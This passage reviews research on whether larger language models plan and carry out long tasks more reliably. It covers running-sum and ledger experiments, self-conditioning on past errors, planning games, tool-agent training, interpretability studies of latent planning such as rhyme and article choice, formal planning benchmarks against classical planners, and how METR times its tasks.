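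Unequal difficulty has the best support of these explanations because it appears directly in repeated attempts at tasks of similar length. Estimates of horizons at high success rates are especially uncertain. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Zhao recommends running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths to find out how the hazard changes within a task.

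## Experiments that change model size and little else

Under the horizon formula, a model with a lower error rate can complete longer tasks, but only experiments can show whether larger models have lower error rates. The best comparisons use models of several sizes from one family, because these have the same developer and similar designs and training data.

Even within a family, training compute usually rises with parameter count, and the developer may train the sizes differently after the main stage.

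### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by having models keep a running sum. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the total so far and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "river" (40) and "stone" (−12), the correct replies are 40 and then 28. The model only has to carry out the steps, because the words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the facts.

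The experiment tested two open-weight model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion). Each model worked through 100 sequences of words and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

All the models except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but the larger ones went on for many more turns before making a mistake. This improvement showed no sign of levelling off within the sizes tested. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the sequences still had an error-free total within 15 turns. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, the share would not have fallen below half until turn 69. The model's average accuracy must therefore have been about 95.5% or lower, which means it was less accurate on later turns than on its nearly perfect first turn.

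Larger models' greater knowledge can't explain their advantage here, although people often give it as the reason. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may contain several internal circuits for the same operation, whose errors partly cancel out. They tried to imitate this by drawing many answers from Gemma 3 12B in each turn and taking the most common one, but this helped only a little. Their explanation could still be right, since voting on finished answers differs from combining calculations inside a model.

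They also broke the task into parts. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over long sequences. They slowly became less accurate when adding supplied numbers to a running total, and did considerably worse when they also had to look up the numbers. The difficulty is mostly keeping track of the total while doing something else.

Some of Qwen3-8B's disadvantage came from not following the required format. It often wrote its working in the space reserved for the answer, as in "39 + 51 = 90", which the rules forbade and the experimenters marked as wrong. The other models made such errors less often, in around a tenth of replies, and these errors probably don't explain the whole trend.

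*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the same four sizes of Qwen3 on a different task, processing a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code, and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Each size did the task 20 times.

Larger models were better at recognising duplicates. After step 173, the chance of a first error of this kind was about 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion model and 0.05% for the 32-billion model. The last two figures are based on only five and two errors, so the difference between them could be chance. Counting the records did not improve as steadily with size. The 4-billion model lost count in 14 of its 20 runs, the 8- and 14-billion models never did, and the 32-billion model did in two.

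The 32-billion model also tended to fail early or not at all. In five of its 20 runs it made its first mistake of any kind within 25 steps, and in six it made none in 400 steps. Only two of the 8-billion model's 20 runs did either. With so few runs, this is only suggestive, but if the pattern is real, a single average error rate would poorly describe how the larger model fails.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

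In the running-sum task, the models became less accurate as the turns went on. The growing history may make the dictionary and the latest total harder to use, or a model may become more likely to make mistakes when the history contains its earlier ones, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format. In one version every earlier total was correct, and in others a chosen share were wrong. They then measured step accuracy at turn 100. Step accuracy depends only on the latest update, so a planted error did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

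When the history is fully correct, any fall in accuracy since the first turn must come from the history's length. Larger models lost less accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When the history was equally long but contained errors, these models also became less accurate, and more errors led to larger drops.

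Increasing model size therefore largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not the problem of past mistakes. The paper also claims in one place that self-conditioning grows with size. The evidence for this is weaker, because a model that starts near 100% accuracy has further to fall. A plausible mechanism is that larger models are better at continuing a text in the most likely way. This helps when the prompt contains good examples, but the most likely continuation of a page of wrong sums may be another wrong sum.

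Models also repeat mistakes that they would have been unlikely to make themselves. *Pigeonholing* (2026) planted randomly chosen wrong answers in conversations with multiple-choice questions and found that more than three quarters of the models' later wrong choices repeated a planted answer.

Serval planted a different kind of error by adding 10 to Qwen3-8B's count of records at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. The model still added one each time, so the planted error caused no new ones, and each later count would be right under the scoring rule for the running sum. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs, but this required an outside source that already had the correct count.

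Another remedy is to remove old turns. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the prompt, the models lasted longer. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total. But *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that an agent's mistakes also have effects outside its history. If an agent has overwritten the wrong file, deleting the record leaves the file damaged and the agent unaware of it. The paper notes that the experiments on self-conditioning used planted histories with no environment, so they could not separate the effects of the record from those of the damage.

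There is some evidence of similar behaviour in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. Typically, the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful action. These judgements are subjective, and an agent might also repeat an action because it can't think of a better one.

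### What thinking changes

The results so far come from models that had to answer immediately. When Qwen3 models ran in their thinking mode, which uses reasoning training, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reasoning training rewards a model for being right, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The software also removed the written reasoning of earlier turns from the history, so the model worked on each turn more independently. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not fix the problem, which suggests that the training matters, although the comparison is between different model families.

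Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. In this version of the task, the experimenters gave the model many words at once and looked for the largest number of words it could add up correctly in at least 80% of attempts. Without written reasoning, none of the models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, managed more than about six. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, but R1, its version with reasoning training, managed more than 100.

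No increase in model size in these experiments had a comparable effect. GPT-5 with thinking did best, at 2,176 steps, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 432, Grok 4 with 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 120. These models date from 2025, and most of their sizes are undisclosed, so the ranking can't show how much size contributed.

Adding a list of numbers is a favourable case, because a model can in principle add many of them in parallel. The experimenters also tested multiplication of 2 × 2 matrices (tables of numbers), which generally has to be done in sequence. Even the largest models could not multiply two matrices without written reasoning, but they could multiply many more with it.

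Model size still mattered when the models reasoned in writing. All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models failed without written reasoning when each turn contained two words, and succeeded with it. But with ten words per turn, the larger models in each family again lasted for more turns, even though all the models were using written reasoning.

Larger models also seem to depend more on their written reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered a step of a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answer changed accordingly. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered step 16% to 18% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model did so at least 97% of the time. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 showed the same trend. On puzzles involving a series of swaps, capable models could sometimes solve two swaps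 without writing out the steps, but almost never four or more. Larger models are thus better at using written reasoning, but they still need it for tasks like these.

### Games that require planning

The running sum excludes planning by design. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, used three simple games in which the model has to choose its own actions:

- In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list until it matches a target. To turn A, B, C, D, E into A, C, E, it deletes B and then D, which has moved from fourth place to third. It must work from left to right, and a wrong deletion is final.
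- In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching structure for a particular value and can reveal the branches below only one point at a time.
- In GridWorld, it crosses a grid to reach a goal without spending too much, and stepping into a hole costs extra.

A computer can work out the best moves in all three games, so the experimenters knew at every step whether the agent had chosen one of them. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote short reasoning before each action but did not use thinking mode.

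Qwen3-32B did better than Qwen3-8B in every game, although both succeeded far less often on longer tasks. In some settings an agent almost never succeeded even though more than 60% of its moves were among the best available. Errors compound here as they do in the running sum, and the effect is especially severe in ListWorld, where one mistake ends the attempt.

Rakhsha and colleagues then gave the agents perfect help with one part of the task and measured how much it raised their success. A planning hint describes the next small subtask on an optimal route. State tracking accurately describes the current situation, such as the agent's position on the grid. History pruning removes all earlier steps from the prompt and leaves only that description.

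Larger models succeed more often to begin with, so they have less room to improve. To make the comparison fair, the experimenters gave larger models longer tasks, chosen so that every size started with about the same success rate, around 30% in ListWorld and TreeWorld and around 75% in GridWorld.

| Help | 4 and 8 billion parameters | 14 and 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Planning hint | Improved success | Improved success by a similar amount |
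| State tracking | Smaller benefit | Larger benefit |
| History pruning | Improved success | Reduced success |

Small models evidently had trouble with long histories and did better without them. Larger models could extract useful information from the history, which fits the finding that length is less of a problem for them in the running sum. The reason they gained more from state tracking is less obvious, but they may be better at using an accurate description once they have it.

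The planning result is the most relevant to the claim that larger models plan better. If increasing model size had eliminated the planning problem faster than the other problems, hints should have helped large models less. They helped about equally, so planning still limited the larger models on their longer tasks. The larger models did handle longer tasks at the same success rate, but the experiment can't separate the effect of better plans from that of fewer slips.

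These are averages over three very different games, and a different choice of games could have changed them. Planning hints helped in GridWorld, state tracking helped most in TreeWorld, and history pruning helped most in ListWorld, where it benefited all the Qwen3 sizes.

### The same training at several sizes

Developers train modern agents specifically for tool use, so a fair test of size should include that training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the same training to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on TravelPlanner, in which an agent searches databases of flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. An itinerary succeeds only if it meets every requirement, including the user's budget and preferences and common-sense rules such as not inventing a hotel.

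The researchers first trained the models to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a larger DeepSeek model, each with about nine tool calls. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 1,000 further requests, trying several ways of rewarding them, and tested each resulting model on 1,000 new requests.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training for the task | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
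| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Reinforcement, credit for each requirement met | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Reinforcement, credit for complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Reinforcement, moving from the first kind of credit to the second | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Larger models did better with every kind of training, which is perhaps the best controlled evidence that size helps with planning as well as execution. After training with credit for each requirement, models of all three sizes passed at least 95% of the common-sense checks. But the smallest model satisfied all of the user's own constraints in 33% of itineraries, compared with 67% for the largest. To meet a budget, a room preference and a dietary rule together, the agent must weigh choices against each other, which is closer to planning than keeping a total is.

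The table also shows that without training, the 7-billion-parameter model was as useless as the smallest. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added about 16 points when the models were trained with one reward and only 7 with another. Wu and colleagues caution that their results stop at 7 billion parameters and may not carry over to much larger models.

A second set of models, which Alibaba trained to research questions on the web, shows the same pattern. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) reports average accuracy of 20.4% with a billion parameters, 32.7% with 4 billion and 48.9% with 30 billion. The largest is a mixture of experts that activates only about 3 billion parameters per token, so its advantage over the 4-billion model probably has little to do with computation per token. The 30-billion model also outscored Kimi K2, which reached 29.6% with about thirty times as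 many parameters, so comparing only those two models could wrongly suggest that larger size reduces accuracy.

*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) used the same recipe to train models of several sizes to ask for useful information, and the benefit did not rise steadily with parameter count. The paper measured each model's gain over its own performance before training, so a large model could gain less and still be better overall. It also trained the largest size only once.

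Comparisons across model families are much noisier. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tested 24 models on tasks that require software tools, and the two largest scored highest. Among models with fewer than about 30 billion parameters, however, one with 4 billion beat every model with 7 or 8 billion. Models with exactly 8 billion succeeded in all three attempts on 13% to 22% of tasks.

### From 32 billion parameters to a trillion

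The experiments support the first link, but only from 4 to 32 billion parameters, an eightfold increase. Reaching a trillion would take a further 31-fold increase. The Qwen3 models in these experiments are also dense, while a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 activates only 32 billion parameters per token. Kimi K2 is therefore the same size as Qwen3-32B when measured by active parameters, and nobody has established whether an extrapolation should use its active or total count.

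*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that models with around 70 billion parameters can keep exact track of about 28 steps before their accuracy breaks down, compared with 19 or 20 for models with 7 or 8 billion. This limit grew roughly with the square root of a model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. The relationship was fitted to only four models, but if it held for larger ones, doubling the limit would require four times the width and therefore at least 16 times the parameters in a dense model.

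DeepSeek's V4 family allows a comparison between V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller V4 Flash, which has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active, according to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report on a later compact model, gives results for all three models at their highest thinking settings on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, and SEC-Bench Pro, which tests them on computer security.

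| Benchmark | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7% | 87.9% | 90.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 7.6% | 11.8% | 30.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 7.0% | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 30.9% | 56.4% | 62.8% |

V4 Pro beat V4 Flash on all four tests, as the first link predicts. But the later compact model beat V4 Pro on all four, and by a wide margin on the two hardest versions of Terminal-Bench. Between these models, improvements in design and training raised scores more than a greater than fivefold increase in total parameters did. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and the two V4 models may have differed in more than size.

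The artificial tasks also measure only what a model can do unaided, while a working agent would use a calculator for a long sum. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model with about 5.5 billion active parameters made 196 tool calls in a row, each depending on the last, and carried the exact intermediate values from one to the next. The tools did the arithmetic, and the researchers managed what stayed in the prompt. A short horizon on the running sum therefore doesn't mean that an agent built on the same model will fail at long jobs.

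Inclusion AI's Ling 2.0 family, described in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), uses one mixture-of-experts design at three sizes, from 16 billion to a trillion total parameters. A stricter experiment would give all three models the same later training and test them on the running-sum task and LUMINA's games. This would replace much of the extrapolation with measurement.

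## Evidence of planning inside models of different sizes

A model's success at a task that needs planning, such as LUMINA's games, does not show whether it prepared for later steps while producing earlier ones. Researchers therefore examine its activations, the numbers it calculates to produce each token. Most study very short texts, where they can specify which later word a plan would be about.

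### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" in the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that it was considering rhymes in advance, rather than looking for one only at the end of the line.

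When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans.

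*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Haiku's weights are not public. Later studies have therefore used open models, which also come in several sizes.

### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as the word the model will write eight tokens later. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain information about that word. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information, and a later word can be predictable without planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its later output, but the model has no need to plan.

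An intervention changes the model's activations while it is running. If removing the representation of a word stops the model from writing that word later, the representation helped cause the model to write it.

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions, and testing either one requires intervening on the model. In forward planning, a representation of a word or idea causes the model to produce it later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned one fit. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and may need that representation to write "is Austin". That is only forward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

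They also showed how a probe can mislead. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probes did fairly well for some models. The experimenters then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal, but the models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The wording before the animal's name wasn't specific to one animal either. One model wrote of a "small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

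### "A" or "an" accountant

Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning using the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Their test had 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, and 105 of them called for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without planning, so they scored the two articles separately.

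In tests, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters were all good at writing "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

The small models sometimes failed even when they knew the later word. In a similar test, the models completed sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The small ones often wrote "are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb. The 8-billion-parameter model got a perfect score on this test, so 14 billion parameters is not a general threshold for planning. On a third test, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", even the largest models got no more than 60% of the "la" cases right.

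To find out how the models chose the article, the researchers used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward layers in a more readable form. A transcoder re-expresses a layer's calculation using 163,840 features, most of which are zero for any given token. Each feature ideally represents one concept, whereas a single activation in the model often contributes to several unrelated ones. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. They can then draw a circuit, a diagram showing how much each feature contributes to other features and to the final output. In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for the example above, features for "accountant" activate features for saying "an", which make that article more likely.

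A circuit is an approximation, because transcoders don't reproduce the layers exactly. Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested the planning features by intervening on them in two ways:

- Where a model had correctly written "an", they set the features for the planned noun to zero. This made "an" less likely.
- Where a model had wrongly written "a", they multiplied those features by five. This made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion models.

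Neither change had much effect on sentences that called for "a", probably because a model can write the more common article without planning. Multiplying randomly chosen features by five didn't help. The effects were also much weaker when the experimenters prevented the planning features from influencing other features, which makes it unlikely that "accountant" simply has a built-in association with "an".

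The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models thus had part of the mechanism. They had many planning features active when they correctly chose "an" and far fewer when they failed. The two smallest models seldom had any active. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active even when it made a mistake, so activating the right features is not always enough to choose the right word.

Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, also affects the results. Before it, most of the Qwen3 models wrote "an" correctly more often but were much worse at writing "is" in the sentences about numbers of animals. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in how well they plan, and which one does better can depend on the task.

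### Couplets in open models

Choosing an article requires looking only one word ahead, whereas a rhyme comes at the end of a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

Based on their circuits, the larger models seem to use a simpler method than Haiku's. They start the second line with little planning. As the line nears its end, features that detect the approaching end direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieves the sound it has to match. It chooses a rhyming word only after that.

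The experimenters checked this by suppressing the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosting a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then had the model complete each while still boosting the new sound. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the different words in the altered line didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

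The models showed some signs of shorter plans. A few circuits contained a feature for a word, such as "night", before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting such features in simple children's stories sometimes led a model to write a suitable phrase before the word, and larger models did this more often. Even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the results contained the word, made sense and had a suitable lead-up.

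Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion about small models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found evidence of forward and backward planning in all of them, though it was weaker in the small ones. In one test, they took the second line a model had written for a rhyming couplet, removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model fill in the missing word. The models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have led towards it.

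The two results may not conflict. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, and the model could still have used it to find a rhyme, which would hide a small contribution from the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model could get the rhyme only from the second. But a line that ends "bathed in golden" makes "light" likely even if the model chose that rhyme only two or three words earlier. In Gemma 2 9B, one model they examined closely, the attention components that carried the rhyme mostly affected words near the end of the line. Their result is therefore good evidence that small models plan, but weaker evidence that they plan a whole line.

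Whether a model plans also depends on the task. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no sign that it had chosen "habit" before reaching the last word. But the same model sometimes planned on short programming problems. One problem asked for the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. As the model wrote the formula's opening bracket, a feature for the later "2" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model abandoned the formula and wrote a different program, which failed the tests.

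### Readable plans and plans in use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) directly compared probes and interventions, using couplets and 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The largest was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Researchers trained some probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break, and others from the first word of the new line. If a model prepares its rhyme at the line break, the first kind of probe should do better. In all three model families tested, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3, this advantage was greater in the largest model than in the smallest. In Gemma 3 it rose from 11 percentage points with 1 billion parameters to 38 with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters, but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

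The researchers used an intervention called activation patching. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright", then on the same line ending in "fear", and copied the activations at one position from the second run into the first. If the model then wrote a line that rhymed with "fear", the information at that position affected its choice. The table shows how often models switched to the new rhyme after patching at the last word of the first line or at the line break.

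| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The high figures for patching at the last word are hard to interpret, because patching there may change a plan or may just change the word that the model attends to when producing a rhyme. The line break has no sound of its own, so an effect there is better evidence of planning. Only Gemma 3 27B showed a substantial effect at the line break. Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters, did not, even though a probe could read the rhyme there.

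Maar and colleagues found the same effect in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which is smaller than several models that don't show it. Greater size evidently makes future rhymes easier to read from the activations, but it doesn't reliably lead a model to form a plan at the line break and use it. Some of the difference must come from design or training, though nobody has identified which aspect. The patching experiment used only five pairs of prompts for each model.

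### From one line to a day's work

An agent's plan may need many steps that depend on one another, and a puzzle can measure how many such steps a model can work out internally. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used a graph in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model is given a target at the end of one branch and must immediately name the first point on the way there. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the route back from the target.

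A tiny model with 1.6 million parameters learned to do this for routes that required three planning steps. With further training on the puzzle, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o managed five. Qwen3-32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as the tiny model but managed only two more steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only by putting examples in the prompt, reached seven. These figures are generous, because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing. Models taught to write out the route solved puzzles with twenty steps, the most attempted.

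The limit seems to come partly from how models learn. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some with eight steps, although training directly on eight-step puzzles failed. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small models learned at least 15 steps by practising on easy puzzles alongside hard ones. Better training might therefore help more than adding parameters.

Models don't seem to foresee the results of long calculations either. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed Qwen3-32B and a specially trained 7-billion-parameter model as they reasoned in writing. In one task, the smaller model had to count how often a digit appeared and report whether the total was even or odd. The probe did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when the probe's accuracy jumped above 90%. But a model could have a plan for the whole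 calculation without having its answer, just as a person can plan to count some coins without knowing the total.

No published study appears to have looked for latent planning in a model known to have a trillion parameters. The need to train new transcoders for each model is a serious obstacle. Patching requires only the weights and enough computing power, so researchers could in principle run Ma and Rui's test on Kimi K2.

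Even a clear result on couplets would be weak evidence about whether a model could plan a day's work with tools. That work requires decisions that a model doesn't face when it prepares "an" for "accountant". For example, an agent that moves a shop's records to a new database must decide what to copy first, how to check the copy and what to do if the check fails. Some of those decisions depend on results it hasn't seen yet.

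An agent with a short latent planning horizon may still be able to carry out multi-step tasks, because it can write its plan down and reread it at each step. Latent planning would then matter mainly for smaller choices, such as how to begin a function so that the rest of it will work. The experiments give some reason to expect larger models to make these choices better, but they don't test the quality of written plans.

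## Task lengths and planning scores across released models

The strongest agents run on models whose sizes are mostly secret, so outsiders can't vary size alone in an experiment, but they can give many released models the same tasks and compare the results. These comparisons cover a much wider range of ability than the experiments on Qwen3, but each new model usually differs from the last in more than size.

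### Plans that a program can check

A formal planning task consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of allowed actions. For example, block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. A valid plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Someone who put A on B before moving B onto C would have to take A off again, because B can't move while A is on it.

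Researchers usually write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, which defines exactly what each action requires and changes. A program can then check a plan by carrying out its actions one by one. Other programs, called classical planners, solve the tasks by searching through possible sequences of actions.

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues used planning tasks to argue that language models could not plan reliably. The block-stacking tasks in their PlanBench dataset have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, yet early models often failed on them. When researchers replaced the meaningful names in such tasks with random strings but kept the logic the same, the models failed almost completely. This suggested that the models were matching familiar text instead of working out a plan. Kambhampati concluded that any plan from a language model needs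 an external check.

Models with reasoning training did better, but still much worse than classical planners. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from past planning competitions. OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in thinking mode did best, each solving 63.4%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two problems. With thinking mode off, Sonnet 3.7 solved 58.1%.

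Model size was a poor predictor of the results. Only 13.9% of the actions planned by Llama's 405-billion-parameter model were executable, compared with 55.9% for a smaller Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Some of the competition problems date from 2000, so the models' training data may have included solutions.

### Language models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reduced this risk by using 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks were much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models received the formal description, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. The three classical planners, LAMA (a common baseline) and the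 competition winners DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes per task.

Corrêa and colleagues first published the paper in November 2025, and a later version includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how many tasks each system solved, first with the original names and then with every name replaced by a random string.

| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
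| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

These results overturn the earlier finding for the best models. It is less clear whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, because it won in four domains and lost in the other four. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, it solved 44 tasks to the planner's 23, a lead of 21 compared with 11 overall. It solved only 16 of the Rovers tasks, about half as many as the planner. A different choice of domains could therefore have reversed the ranking. The planners also ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while the language models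 needed large clusters of specialised chips.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that, despite the random names, it consistently recognised four of the domains, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from their structure. It could then have drawn on similar puzzles from its training data. But it never recognised the other four domains, and it still solved 134 of their tasks, down from 141 under the original names. Its total for the recognised domains also fell by seven, so recognition doesn't appear to explain much of its success.

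The models wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps. By the horizon formula, even a 50% chance of completing 200 steps without corrections requires an error rate of about 0.35% per step. But a long plan doesn't always require looking far ahead. In the block-stacking tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers. This strategy makes planning easy and leaves a long series of simple steps to execute. It also wastes moves, which didn't matter here because any valid plan counted. Classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

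Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 was probably due to training on problems that require reasoning. Their results can't separate the effect of this training from that of model size, because DeepSeek-R1 is the only model in the table with a published parameter count. Testing DeepSeek-V3, R1's counterpart without reasoning training, would have helped separate the two.

### How METR times its tasks

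Formal puzzles come with complete rules, which most work does not. METR measures its time horizon on more practical tasks. Of the original 170, Kwa and colleagues took 97 from a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another seven are research-engineering problems that take about eight hours each, and 66 are single steps that take seconds. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program to do it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

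METR measured how long these tasks take by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt them, with bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes some long tasks look shorter than they are, because often fewer than half of the attempts at long tasks succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had to rely on researchers' estimates.

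Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked the attempts. METR then fitted the S-shaped curve described earlier to find each agent's 50% horizon. It plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this slope than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the models' horizons in the same direction.

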